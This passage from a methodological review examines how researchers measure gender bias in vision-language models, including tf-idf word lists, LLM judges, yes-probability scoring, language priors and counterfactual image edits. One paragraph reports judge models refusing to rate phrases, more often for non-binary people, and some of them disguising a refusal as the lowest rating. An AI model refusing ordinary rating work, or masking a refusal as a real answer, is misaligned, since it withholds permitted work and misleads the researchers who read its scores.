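For images, GPT-4o described pictures generated by DALL-E 3, and LLaVA described pictures generated by Stable Diffusion. Each model received four kinds of prompt: subjective (asking for opinions, feelings or emotions), stereotypical (any stereotypes linked to the picture), implicit (the first words that came to mind) and lexical (adjectives, nouns and verbs). The stereotypical prompt has the same weakness as the question about what Americans think, because a model can correctly name a stereotype without sharing it.

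Raj and colleagues scored the words by tf-idf, a measure from document search. It multiplies the number of times a word occurs with a description of a person by a weight that shrinks as the word occurs with more descriptions. In its usual form,

tf-idf = n × ln(D / d)

where n is the word's count for one description, D is the number of descriptions and d is the number whose texts contain the word at all. Suppose that "loving" occurs 3 times for women and turns up for 20 of 400 descriptions, while "elegant" occurs 120 times for women and turns up for 200. "Loving" scores 3 × ln 20 = 9 and "elegant" scores 120 × ln 2 = 83. Tf-idf therefore doesn't share PMI's preference for rare words.

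But the formula doesn't account for how often the model uses the word for other groups. "Elegant" would score 83 for women whether the model used it once for men or a thousand times, because "man" counts as one description either way. The formula would also fail in a study that compared only women and men. Any word used for both would get a weight of ln(2/2) = 0, so "elegant" would score 0, while "loving", used three times for women and never for men, would score 2.1.

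The significance filter has two steps, and both are hard to interpret. Raj and colleagues write that the first step keeps scores *within* one standard deviation of the mean, which would discard the strongest associations. They appear to have kept the scores outside that range instead, because 30% to 34% of the text associations of Llama 3, the open model in the word-completion test, passed this step, and about 32% of values in a normal distribution lie outside the range.

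The second step is a test at the 5% level. In the four kinds of image description, between 2.4% and 6.2% of the associations that passed the first step also passed the second. A 5% test would pass about 5% of associations if none were real, or if it simply marked the highest scores, so passing is not good evidence that an association is real. The published data include p-values corrected for the number of tests, which are a better guide.

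GPT-4o then rated the remaining associations from 1 (not at all biased) to 5 (extremely biased). On a sample of 500, its ratings matched people's 73.68% of the time. How much of that agreement could be chance depends on how the ratings were spread. If people and GPT-4o each gave one rating 60% of the time and each of the other four 10% of the time, they would agree by chance in 40% of cases. GPT-4o would then have achieved 56% of the possible improvement over chance, which is respectable but leaves many words on which it and people disagree. GPT-4o was also rating some of its own output, and Raj and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's biases can affect its ratings.

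### Subtracting the objective words

A stereotype in a description may come from the image generator, or the describing model may have added it. To separate the two, Raj and colleagues also had the describing model write an objective description of each image. They attributed the associations in the objective descriptions to the image generator, removed them from the associations in the other descriptions, and attributed the rest to the describing model.

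The subtraction is a sensible idea, but it ignores how often each word appears. If "elegant" is associated with women in both the objective and the subjective texts, the method removes it, even if the model uses it in 2% of the objective descriptions and 40% of the subjective ones. Most of that difference comes from the describing model, but the method attributes none of it to that model. Comparing the two frequencies would preserve the difference.

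Different words for the same thing cause the opposite error. Suppose the generator draws women smiling more often than it draws men smiling. The objective text contains "smiling" and the subjective text contains "cheerful". Since "cheerful" isn't among the objective words, it isn't subtracted and counts as the describing model's bias, although the smile was in the picture.

The method also assumes that the describing model's own habits don't affect the objective text. The BASIC models wrote "elegant" mostly for women even though Choi and colleagues had asked them to describe people objectively. Here, a habit like that would make the image generator appear more biased. Raj and colleagues mention a related difficulty. When "black" is associated with lawyers, it may refer to their clothes rather than their race.

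GPT-4o and LLaVA are also difficult to compare because they described images from different generators. LLaVA's more negative descriptions could partly reflect the Stable Diffusion images it was given. Giving both models the same images would have avoided this problem.

### Who decides that a word is a stereotype

The subtraction assumes that objective physical descriptions are gender-neutral. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) tested that assumption with a dataset called GAPA, which contains 316 physical descriptions such as "an hourglass figure" and "a chiseled jawline". Of these, 170 came from language models, 50 from study participants and 96 from six popular novels. Then 304 people in the United States gave 14,706 ratings of how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has the attribute.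 Each participant rated a given phrase for only one gender, so nobody compared the genders directly.

People associated 53% of the phrases significantly more with one gender than with the others. Telling a model to avoid "she" and describe only what is visible therefore doesn't make its text gender-neutral. A judge model that checks for offensive words would probably not flag "an hourglass figure", even though a reader would picture a woman.

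The 53% might not hold for another collection of phrases. The study participants supplied their 50 phrases while explaining why a face looked like a woman's, a man's or a non-binary person's, so those phrases were likely to be gendered. Among them, the ratings for women and men had a correlation of −0.61, so people tended not to expect the same phrases for both. Among the phrases from novels, many of which people say about anyone, the correlation was 0.27.

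GAPA also shows how well language models predict readers' associations, which matters if they are to act as judges. Wan and colleagues asked 16 models the same question. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.74 for women, 0.63 for men and 0.57 for non-binary people. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.67. The models also avoided the ends of the scale, although people used all of it. If a judge recognises associations with women better than those with men, it will filter the two word lists with different accuracy, which will cause some of the difference between them.

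Some of the judge models also refused to rate certain phrases, far more often for non-binary people than for women or men. Some refused by choosing 1, the lowest rating, which anyone reading only the numbers would mistake for a judgement that the phrase was very unlikely.

GAPA's ratings measure whether readers connect a phrase with women, so even predicting them perfectly wouldn't show which words belong on a list of stereotypes. Wan and colleagues note that this connection may reflect how common a feature is, or what people expect others to say, as well as stereotypes. Whether a word demeans women is a separate matter. As with "pregnant" in the books, a word can go with women and demean nobody, while "bossy" can be unfair to a woman even in text that calls men bossy just as often. Raj and colleagues count any strong link between a job and a gender as a bias, so their list of gender biases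 in generated images includes "doctor" with "women", although most people would say the stereotype links doctors with men. Howard and colleagues asked their judge for words that are stereotypical or offensive, a filter that would leave quite different words from the same list.

No choice of judge will settle this disagreement, but researchers can keep the judge from adding to it. Howard and colleagues told their judge which group each list described, so it could have kept a word because of the group's name. Mixing the women's and men's words and removing the labels would show how much the name matters. The judge also needs the sentences the words came from, so that it can distinguish a description of a woman facing prejudice from one that expresses prejudice. If researchers also publish the words the judge discarded, readers who disagree with its decisions can make their own list.

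## Scoring a fixed list of traits by the model's probabilities

Howard et al. and Raj et al. needed a judge because their models could write any word. Researchers don't need one if they choose the words in advance and ask the model about each. In the main study of this kind, *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, Girrbach et al. asked 22 open models from 2023 and 2024 about one personality trait, skill or occupation at a time.

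This method scores traits using the model's probabilities instead of collecting descriptions. Before writing each token, which is a word or piece of a word, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Anyone who runs an open model can read these probabilities. A trait's score is the probability that the model's next token means yes.

### One question at a time

The list has 20 traits (ten positive, such as "friendly" and "wise", and ten negative, such as "greedy"), 21 skills taken from a collection of résumés, and 40 occupations. A typical question is "Does the person shown in this image possess the quality of being honest?", followed by three lettered options (yes, no and unsure) and an instruction to pick one. Girrbach and colleagues varied the wording and the order of the options so that no result would depend on one phrasing. There are 648 possible versions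 of the prompt for each of the three groups of items.

The chosen attributes can't be seen in a picture, so "unsure" is the sensible answer. However, 12 of the 22 models preferred it in less than 15% of prompts. InternVL2-26B, one of the largest, preferred it in 57%.

The images are 5,000 photographs of adults, half of them women. They come in five sets of 1,000: FairFace portraits cropped tightly, FairFace portraits cropped loosely, and three collections that show more of the scene (MIAP, Phase and PATA). The researchers used another model, InternVL2-40B, to flag pictures in which a job was recognisable, then removed them. This removed nearly half of PATA's images.

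For each item, the gap between women and men is

gap = average P(yes) over women's images − average P(yes) over men's images

so a positive gap means that the model links the item more with women. Girrbach and colleagues subtract in the other order, which only reverses the sign. They tested each gap with a two-sample t-test and counted it as a bias if p was below 0.001. With 81 items, a model with no real gaps would produce about 0.08 false positives on average, so the multiple-testing problem that troubles long word lists hardly arises.

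### What the models linked with women and men

Averaged over the models, the traits that leaned most towards women were "friendly", "creative", "enthusiastic", "generous" and "passionate". Eight of the ten traits that leaned most towards men were negative, including "irritable", "stubborn", "arrogant" and "moody". The other two were "humble" and "wise".

The models associated more skills with women than with men. The strongest associations with women were for communicating effectively, maintaining consistency, multitasking, planning and following protocols. Only leading and working under pressure were consistently associated with men, although the three Bunny models associated several more skills with men.

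The gender associations of occupations mostly matched the US workforce, with hairdressers, nurses and secretaries leaning towards women and carpenters and construction workers towards men. "Cleaner" was an exception, leaning towards men although women hold 88% of US jobs as maids and housekeeping cleaners. In Howard and colleagues' lists, "maid" leaned clearly towards women, so the result for this kind of work may depend on which noun the researchers choose.

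The models might have associated negative traits with men because the list contained insults that people use mainly for men. To check, Girrbach and colleagues repeated the test with 24 adjectives from Hoyle and colleagues' study of books. The four most strongly associated with men were "sullen", "weird", "notorious" and "awful", all of which describe women more often than men in the books. The models associated "brave" and "courteous" with women, although the books use these words more for men. These associations seem to depend more on whether a word is flattering than on how books use it. This fits the BASIC results, in which all eight models described women more positively.

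### Ranking models by the share of significant gaps

Girrbach and colleagues ranked the models by the share of items with a significant gap. For traits, the share was 95% in Bunny-8B and BakLLaVA and above 60% in every other model except MobileVLM-1.7B, where it was about 15%. For skills, the share ranged from 10% in LLaVA-RLHF-7B to 95% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. With only 20 traits, each one accounts for five percentage points of a model's share, so small differences in rank mean little.

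The larger problem is that significance depends on more than the size of the gap. If s is the standard deviation of P(yes) within each gender and n is the number of images per gender, then

t = gap / (s √(2/n))

and the gap counts if t is beyond about 3.29 in either direction. Take two invented models, each with the same gap on every trait:

| Model | Gap | s | t with 500 images per gender | t with 2,500 | t with 25,000 |
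|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.05 | 3.2 | 7.1 | 22.4 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.30 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 7.5 |

Model B's gaps are twice as large as model A's. But with 2,500 images per gender, all of A's gaps are significant and none of B's are, so A would score 100% for bias and B would score 0%. With 500 images per gender both would score 0%, and with 25,000 both would score 100%.

A model's answers can vary because it responds to details of the pictures, or because the wording and order of the options easily sway it. Erratic answers therefore make a model look fairer. MobileVLM-1.7B, the outlier on traits, is one of the smallest and weakest models in the study, and Girrbach and colleagues suspect that weakness explains its low score. Their attempts to remove bias also weakened the models. Prompt tuning, which adds trainable numbers to the prompt, cut the average share of biased traits in five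 models from 86% to 14%, but the models' scores on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, fell by 59%. This loss of understanding can itself shrink the measured gap.

When a model's answers hardly vary, s is small and trivial gaps pass the test. This could explain why LLaVA-1.5-7B ranked highest on skills, because the model tends to say yes. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reports that it answered yes more than 90% of the time on three tests where about half the correct answers were yes. *VaPR* (2025) reports a lean towards yes in versions of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL too. If LLaVA-1.5-7B also agreed to nearly every skill, its probabilities would all be close to 1. Nobody has checked whether this explains its rank, and lettered options may weaken the tendency to say yes.

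The average absolute gap would be a better basis for ranking, because more images would make it more precise without pushing it towards 100%. Random variation alone makes absolute gaps positive, so the average needs to be compared with a chance level, which can be estimated by shuffling the gender labels. Konavoor and colleagues also resampled the statements within each category to show how much the average depended on the choice of statements.

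### An earlier test built on "yes"

Ruggeri and Nozza (2023), in *A Multi-dimensional study on Bias in Vision-Language models*, had already used P(yes) to test four older models. They asked questions such as "Does this person like algebra?" about face photographs and compared two sets of concepts, A and B, for example maths and arts. For an image x,

s(x) = average P(yes) over questions about A − average P(yes) over questions about B

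They averaged s(x) within each group of people, took the absolute value, and then averaged these values over groups and pairs of concepts to get one bias score per model.

Removing the sign before comparing the groups is a mistake. Suppose a model's P(yes) is 0.8 for arts and 0.3 for maths, whoever is in the picture. The average is −0.5 for both women and men, so the bias score is 50% even though the model treats them identically. Something like this may have happened with BLIP, which scored 51.5% for gender, ethnicity and age alike, and with NLX-GPT, which scored 6.2% for all three. The difference between the groups' averages would have been a better measure. On average, the four models linked women more with family and men more with career, but they linked women with maths and men with arts, against the usual stereotype.

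Ruggeri and Nozza also had two models, ViLT and VisualBERT, fill the blank in sentences such as "The individual likes to ___". For each picture, they took the K most probable words and calculated the share that appeared in a lexicon of hurtful words. ViLT's share was 4.67% for pictures of women and 4.36% for pictures of men, while VisualBERT's shares were nearly equal, at 2.69% and 2.70%. ViLT's overall share fell from 5.34% when K was 5 to 4.51% when K was 20, so only results with the same K are comparable.

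VisualBERT tended to complete a sentence with much the same words regardless of the face in the image. Its scores therefore partly reflect the sentence rather than the image, a problem that affects any method based on a model's probabilities.

### Rescaling over the permitted answers

Raw probabilities need some adjustment before they can support a comparison. The simplest adjustment concerns replies outside the options. In most of the 22 models, the three letters took more than 95% of the probability, but in Qwen-VL-Chat, MobileVLM-1.7B and LLaVA-RLHF-13B they took only about 70%. The rest went to tokens that would begin some other reply. Rescaling divides P(yes) by the total for the three letters. Girrbach and colleagues didn't do this, and an invented case shows why it can matter:

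| Images | Yes | No | Unsure | Other tokens | Yes after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Men | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The raw probabilities show a gap of 0.10 towards men. Rescaling removes it, because the model divides its probability among the permitted answers in the same way for both genders. But rescaling also hides that the model would answer outside the options three times as often for women. Readers should know about those replies if they are refusals, so studies should also report the total probability of the answer letters for each gender.

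The most probable letter may also differ from the answer a model goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in text-only models. On survey questions about public issues, the letter and the written answer disagreed 66% of the time for Llama2-7b-Chat and 13% for Llama2-70b-Chat. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, but far from all. When the prompt included a sample answer of "C", the larger model's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. Mismatches are less likely in models that put nearly all their probability on the letters, but anyone using this method should still read a sample of written replies.

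### When the model says yes for everyone

Even after rescaling, a high P(yes) for women may have nothing to do with women. The model may agree that almost anyone is friendly. The probability it gives an answer or a word from the text alone, whatever the image shows, is called the language prior. Researchers can estimate it by asking the same question without an image. Here are four traits from an invented model:

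| Trait | P(yes), women | P(yes), men | P(yes), no image | Women minus men | log₂ (women / no image) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| capable | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| creative | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| moody | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.15 | −0.42 |

"Friendly" ranks first by P(yes) for women, but its P(yes) is the same for men and nearly the same in the prior, which doesn't refer to anyone in particular. Ranking the traits by comparison with the prior, shown in the last column, moves "friendly" down to third. It also puts "capable" first, because this model's P(yes) for "capable" rises when the image shows any person, whether a woman or a man. Only the comparison with men ranks "creative" first.

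On a logarithmic scale, the score for women is log P(women) − log P(no image), and the score for men is log P(men) − log P(no image). Subtracting the second score from the first cancels the prior, log P(no image), and leaves log P(women) − log P(men). Girrbach and colleagues compare women with men on the same question, so they don't need to subtract a prior. Ranking words for women alone requires that subtraction, but the result still won't show that a word is particular to women.

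The prior can also limit the size of a gap. If P(yes) is already 0.98 for men, it can be at most 0.02 higher for women. Log-odds allow for this. A change from 0.96 to 0.98 doubles the odds of yes, while a change from 0.50 to 0.52 raises them by only 8%. Plain probabilities better show how often users will see a different answer, and log-odds are better for detecting an association that the model's tendency to answer yes would otherwise hide.

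### Measuring and removing the language prior

Dividing by a prior is older than generative vision-language models. In *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) applied it to BERT, a text model that fills in blanks. They divided the probability of "he" in "___ is a programmer" by its probability when "programmer" was blank too, did the same for "she", and compared the logarithms. The priors don't cancel in this comparison, because "he" and "she" are different words and one may be more common in such sentences whatever the job. BERT associated 80% of positive traits and 79% of negative ones more with "he". Girrbach and colleagues chose their 20 traits from the same collection of adjectives, but the models they tested largely associated positive traits with one gender and negative traits with the other.

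For models that see images, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, scored how well a text fits an image by

P(text | image) / P(text)^α

They estimated P(text) by showing the model images of random noise. An α of 0 leaves the prior in the score, and an α of 1 removes it completely. When α is 1, the logarithm of the score is the PMI between the text and the image, so rare texts again tend to get inflated scores. A value in between is a compromise, and researchers need separate data to choose it well.

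*MASS* (Chung, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses a black image instead of noise and subtracts the prior token by token. The paper tests the method on 723 grey pictures of fruit and vegetables, comparing a model's scores for a caption that gives the true colour (grey) and one that gives the natural colour. With ordinary probabilities, the natural colour scored higher for about a third of the 20 kinds. After the subtraction, it still did so for only one kind. This is good evidence that associations between words can outweigh what a picture plainly shows.

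The results for gender were mixed. Chung and colleagues measured how far men outnumbered women in the top search result. When the model chose captions for pictures, subtracting the prior reduced the imbalance from 6.6% to 3.5%. When it chose pictures for gender-neutral captions, the imbalance rose slightly, from 8.2% to 9.2%. Subtracting what a model predicts from text also won't remove any gender association it learned from images.

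Newer models still lean on the prior. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, gave five models pictures and sentences with a missing word. In one picture, women play soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the sentence asks what the women are playing. A model that relies on the text may answer volleyball. To measure the strength of the prior, they took the word the model would choose without the picture and calculated

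P(text-only choice) / [P(text-only choice) + P(correct word)]

Across 2,839 items, all five models gave more wrong answers when the score was higher. Easy items could explain part of this, because the score is lowest, at 0.5, when the text alone already gives the right word. Among items where a model had correctly answered separate questions about the picture, accuracy was only 2 to 8 percentage points lower at scores of 0.99 or more. Fang and colleagues also found the effect harder to detect in stronger models. They didn't study gender, but a picture gives a model far less evidence about a person's character than about a game of soccer, so the prior may well matter more for questions about character.

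Telling a model to ignore what it already knows has little effect. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that instructing models to answer only from the image raised accuracy by 1.9 points on tasks such as counting, where models rely heavily on prior knowledge.

The choice of empty input could also change the estimate. Without a picture, a model may reply that it can't see anyone, which makes P(yes) tiny and every trait look strongly associated with women. A grey, black or noisy image gives the model an input, but one unlike anything it normally describes. *HumanVQA* (2026) left the image out where a model allowed it and substituted a plain grey one where it didn't. GPT-6-Luna answered 88.4% of the 960 questions correctly with the image and 54.3% without it. For a study of gender, the average P(yes) over all the pictures of women and men is probably a safer baseline, because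 every picture shows a person.

### Words made of several tokens

A question with lettered options needs the probability of only one token, but a trait word may consist of several. The model may build "graceful" from "grace" and "ful", for example, so researchers have to multiply the probabilities of the two tokens to score the word after "This person is". If "grace" has a probability of 0.02 and "ful" then has a probability of 0.5, "graceful" has a probability of 0.01. Using the probability of "grace" alone would also count every other word that starts with that token.

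Longer words tend to get smaller products. Averaging the logarithms over the pieces, as Chung and colleagues do for whole captions, corrects for length but can overcorrect for single words. Suppose "kind" is one token with a probability of 0.01, and "unpretentious" has three pieces with probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.9. "Kind" is 12 times as likely, but its average log₂ is −6.6 and that of "unpretentious" is −3.4, so the rarer word ranks higher. Its last two pieces raise the average because they are easy to guess from the first. The full product is better for comparing a word's scores between women and men, since the word has the same pieces in both.

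"Kind" may be a complete word or the start of "kindly", so the calculation has to include the probability that the word ends there. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) also points out that several sequences of tokens can spell the same word, and the usual calculation includes only one of them. Some studies have taken shortcuts. Kurita and colleagues dropped words missing from BERT's vocabulary, which left only five of the African American names in one test. *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022) scored some compounds by a single part, such as "living" for "living room", after finding that using a separate blank for each part did no better.

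### A fixed list or an open vocabulary

A fixed list gives every model a score for every word, as in an audit of a matching model, so rare and missing words are no longer a problem. The size of a gap is still hard to compare across models, because some models give probabilities close to 0 or 1 and others stay near 0.5. Each model's ranking of the traits is easier to compare.

This method can only find associations with traits that the researchers put on the list. None of the 20 traits concerns appearance. Girrbach and colleagues deliberately left out words about looks when they chose adjectives from the books, although those words are strongly associated with women there. The method therefore could not have found "elegant" or "beauty", the best-supported associations in the BASIC lists, and the finding that women get the positive traits applies only to the ten positive and ten negative adjectives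 tested. A longer list would help, but asking about each of the 374 words that Hamidieh and colleagues used, once for each of 5,000 images, would take 1.87 million questions per model.

The question also supplies the word, so P(yes) for "moody" may be twice as high for men as for women even if the model never calls anyone moody in a description. P(yes) measures an association that might affect some future answer, while a word list records what the model wrote. Researchers could combine the two by pooling the words that several models use in free descriptions and then asking every model about every word in the pool. This would keep words such as "elegant" in the test and still score all the models on the same vocabulary.

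Researchers may not have access to a closed model's probabilities, and can then only count its answers. Girrbach and colleagues tried this on their open models, counting how often "yes" was the most probable option. The most biased traits stayed nearly the same, as did nine of the ten most biased occupations, but the most biased skills changed more. Counting misses any gap that doesn't change the answer. If P(yes) is 0.40 for women and 0.20 for men, and "no" is more probable for both, the count of "yes" answers is zero for both.

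Sampling answers according to their probabilities would recover some of this difference, but less precisely. With one sampled answer for each of 2,500 women and 2,500 men, and P(yes) near one half, a gap must reach about 0.047 to pass the p < 0.001 test. Reading the probabilities directly would detect a gap a tenth of that size for the invented model A, because its probabilities vary little.

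## Whether the words respond to gender or to something else in the picture

If the pictures of women and men also differ in clothes, objects or backgrounds, a model may be responding to those differences instead of gender. For example, "elegant" could top the women's list because more of the women are standing in hotel lobbies. Researchers can test this by changing the surroundings while keeping the person the same, or by changing the person while trying to keep everything else the same.

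### Changing the surroundings

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, first measured how well a person's gender label can be predicted from the rest of the photograph. They trained classifiers on one feature at a time, using four labelled photograph collections (COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE). Classifiers given only a list of the objects in the picture were right 71% to 81% of the time, against 50% by chance. Those given only the background, with the person blacked out, were right 58% to 66% of the time. Accuracy was 56% to 68% from colours alone, and close to chance from lighting alone except in PHASE.

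They then altered every photograph by shifting its hue, changing its brightness, blacking out 10% to 30% of the objects, or blurring everything except the person. People who checked a sample of the most strongly altered pictures agreed with the original gender label at least 99.5% of the time. Six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about the same traits, skills and occupations that Girrbach and colleagues had used. The bias score is again the gap in "yes" answers, but it is given in percentage points and calculated as the rate for men minus the rate for women, so a negative score means more "yes" answers for women.

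| Model and collection | Alteration | Original score | New score | Relative shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, COCO-gender | Light background blur | −1.13 | −3.01 | 166% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B, COCO-gender | Light background blur | −0.92 | −2.53 | 175% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, MIAP | Strong background blur | −0.65 | −1.97 | 203% |
| InternVL-2.5-8B, MIAP | 10% of objects hidden | 0.83 | 0.42 | 49% |
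| Qwen2-VL-7B, FACET | 10% of objects hidden | 0.65 | 0.92 | 41% |
| EAGLE-8B, MIAP | Strong hue shift | 0.75 | 0.59 | 21% |

Changes in brightness moved the scores by less than 10%, leaving aside scores that were almost zero to begin with.

The percentages look large partly because the original scores are small. No score moved by more than about 2.1 points. The scores are small partly because they appear to average positive and negative gaps over all the questions, so a model could link nurses strongly with women and carpenters strongly with men and still score close to 0.

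In the first three rows, blurring the background made the lean towards women larger. The original backgrounds may have been hiding part of the lean, or the blur itself may have added to it, since a sharp figure against a soft background looks like a studio portrait. The scores of three models (LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and EAGLE) also kept the same sign on all four collections under every alteration. Something about the people themselves therefore seems to determine the direction of the score, although the surroundings affect its size.

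Rankings of models are less robust. On FACET, InternVL scored almost exactly 0. Of the other five models, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased to the second most biased when objects were missing. Hirota and colleagues therefore recommend publishing each bias score with its average shift under such alterations, and they suggest combining the two as

combined score = bias × (1 + α × shift)

where α is a weight that the researcher chooses. They would trust a model with a bias of 0.05 and a shift of 10% more than one with a bias of 0.03 and a shift of 50%. But the formula gives the first model the lower score only if α is above 2. With α at 1, the scores are 0.055 and 0.045, which is the opposite order. Publishing the two numbers separately avoids the problem.

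Features that go with gender also explain only part of the shifts in scores. If they explained them fully, altering the most gendered features should move the scores most. The correlation between how well a feature predicted gender and how much altering it moved the scores was only 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. Object lists predicted gender best, but blurring backgrounds shifted the scores most.

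This study used questions with fixed answers, but the same test would work on word lists. Researchers could blur the backgrounds, collect new descriptions and recompute the score for "elegant". If the word had mostly described lobbies in the background, its score would fall. Pictures can also affect descriptions of other pictures. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026), captions became less biased when synthetic images replaced the example photographs in the prompt.

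### Blue clothes and red clothes

Each BASIC image has white, red and blue versions in which the person and scene were meant to stay the same, so comparing them directly tests the effect of colour. The table shows the lower competence scores that Choi and colleagues found for blue images next to the gender differences. Both columns give average differences within pairs, in standard deviations.

| Model | Competence, blue minus red | Competence, man minus woman |
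|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | −0.14 | −0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | −0.05 | −0.37 |
| InstructBLIP 13B | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| Pixtral 12B | −0.19 | −0.41 |
| Pixtral Large | −0.13 | −0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.16 | −0.05 |

The colour differences are small, but in both Qwen models they are larger than the gender differences. If the 12 blue and red pairs from each scene were counted as a single pair, the result for InstructBLIP 7B would no longer be significant, but the other seven results still would be.

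Choi and colleagues suggest that the models learned human associations with colour, such as red with determination and blue with calm. Alternatively, the words "red" and "blue" in the descriptions could affect the scores by themselves, just as "woman" and "man" could. Removing the colour words before scoring would show whether they do. The images also differ in brightness. Averaged over the three colour channels, the blue images are about 3.6% darker than the white ones, and the red images about 1.8% darker.

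Colour can't explain the gender results in BASIC, because each woman is paired with a man wearing the same colour. But if changing the colour of someone's clothes can shift the scores this much, an unplanned change in the clothes could too.

### How BASIC's pictures of women were made

Each scene in BASIC began as a picture of an Asian man in white clothes against a grey background. Stable Diffusion XL redrew this picture for the other 11 combinations of race and gender, then redrew all 12 pictures with red clothes and with blue clothes. To redraw a picture, the generator adds noise to it and then removes the noise while following a new prompt. The strength setting controls how much noise it adds, from 0, which keeps the original, to 1, which discards nearly all of it. Choi and colleagues used 0.7 for gender and race and 0.8 for colour, so every edit could change much of the picture.

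Every picture of a woman is therefore an edit of a picture of a man. If editing leaves traces, such as smoother skin or softer light, the traces could differ by gender. The number of edits differs only in the Asian pairs, where the woman has had one more edit than the man. In the other five races, the paired woman and man have had the same number of edits. A Black woman in white and a Black man in white, for example, are each one edit away from the seed. If the gap for "elegant" were about as large among Asian pairs as among the rest, the extra edit would be an unlikely cause, but the published results don't separate the gender gap by race.

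Clothing and expression are harder to rule out. The prompt specified "pure white clothes" but no particular garment, so the generator could have drawn a suit on the man and a dress on the woman. The model would then produce "elegant" because of the dress, and it might produce the same word for a man in a dress. Choi and colleagues tried to preserve the rest of the picture by listing "different pose" and "different background" among the things to avoid, but that text contains no information about the pose in the seed.

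Choi and colleagues used two filters, but neither compared the woman's picture with the man's. They acknowledge that facial expression, brightness and posture could still affect the descriptions.

A placebo edit would show how much the editing itself changes the words. Researchers could redraw each man as a man, at the same edit strength, and count how many words change in his description. They could also start half the scenes from a picture of a woman. If "elegant" were equally associated with women in both halves, starting from a picture of a man would not explain the association, though the clothes still might.

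### Pictures in which gender can't be seen

Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested four models on pictures with no visible signs of gender. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate over 800 pictures of workers in 15 occupations, with faces hidden or turned away, and a person discarded any that showed such a sign. The models mostly avoided gender in open descriptions but tended to guess "male" when they had to choose, even for hairdressers. Makeup artist was the only occupation for which all four mostly guessed "female".

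To find out whether the models held other associations internally, Marin-Llobet and colleagues devised a measure called LALS (Latent Association Leaning Score). A vision-language model divides an image into patches and represents each one as a vector, which every layer of the network updates. LALS takes a patch's vector at a given layer, converts it into the space the model uses for text, and finds the 20 nearest words in a list of female words ("mother", "actress") and male words ("father", "actor"). The score is

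LALS = (female words − male words) / 20

A patch with 14 female and 6 male neighbours scores 0.4. An image's score is the average of the 5% of its patch scores that are strongest in either direction. In ten pictures without people, the scores were close to zero, and shuffling the labels on the word list removed 98% of the signal. Both results suggest that LALS measures a real signal.

The researchers then followed the scores through the layers. For firefighters and construction workers, the male signal lasted to the end of the network. For nurses and makeup artists, a female signal peaked about three-quarters of the way through, then weakened but remained. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, a weaker female signal peaked in the middle layers and then collapsed, sometimes becoming male, and the models' guesses for these jobs were mostly male. The researchers never found a male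 signal inside a model that guessed female. Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the later layers suppress female associations before the model answers.

There is good evidence that the middle layers matter. In Qwen2-VL, removing a single gender direction from the image vectors at layer 16 cut the share of nurses the model guessed were female from 65% to 30%. Adding a female direction in the middle layers raised the share of female guesses across three occupations from about 22% to 100%, while adding a random direction of the same size had almost no effect.

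It is less certain that the model suppresses the female signal. The scores come from the image patches, but the model writes its answer at a later position, which can draw on the patches at any layer. A signal could therefore fade from the patches after the model has used it, though that wouldn't explain why only the female signal fades. Marin-Llobet and colleagues say they have not located the parts of the network responsible for this asymmetry. They did find a milder form of it in a version of Qwen2-VL without instruction training. Instruction training, which teaches a model to give careful answers, may therefore strengthen the pattern but doesn't seem to create it.

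Clothing also affected the internal scores. With the pose and scene held constant, a pink hat roughly halved the male signal for construction workers, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female signal for nurses compared with blue ones. The test measured activations in one model, so the words the model would write might not change. But it shows that clothing color, which a researcher might treat as background, can act as a sign of gender inside the model.

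The same picture of a hairdresser can therefore produce "the person" in a description, "male" as a forced guess, and internal vectors that lean female in the middle layers. A word list records only the description, which is the right output to study if the concern is what users read. But other software sometimes uses a model's internal vectors directly, for example to search for images. In a preliminary test, 70% to 80% of the nearest neighbours of pictures of florists and preschool teachers were female reference pictures. The female references mostly showed indoor service scenes, though, so the match may have come from the setting.

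Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested how models infer a gender from an occupation, while a word list records how models describe someone whose gender is already visible. The late layers could process these two tasks quite differently, so the findings don't imply that models suppress words like "elegant" when they describe women.

### Whether gender can be changed alone

Testing a model with counterfactual images such as BASIC's resembles an audit study, in which researchers send out matched job applications that differ only in a sign of race or gender. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that many social scientists regard such studies as the gold standard for detecting discrimination. Likewise, if two images differ only in the person's gender, only gender can explain a difference between their descriptions.

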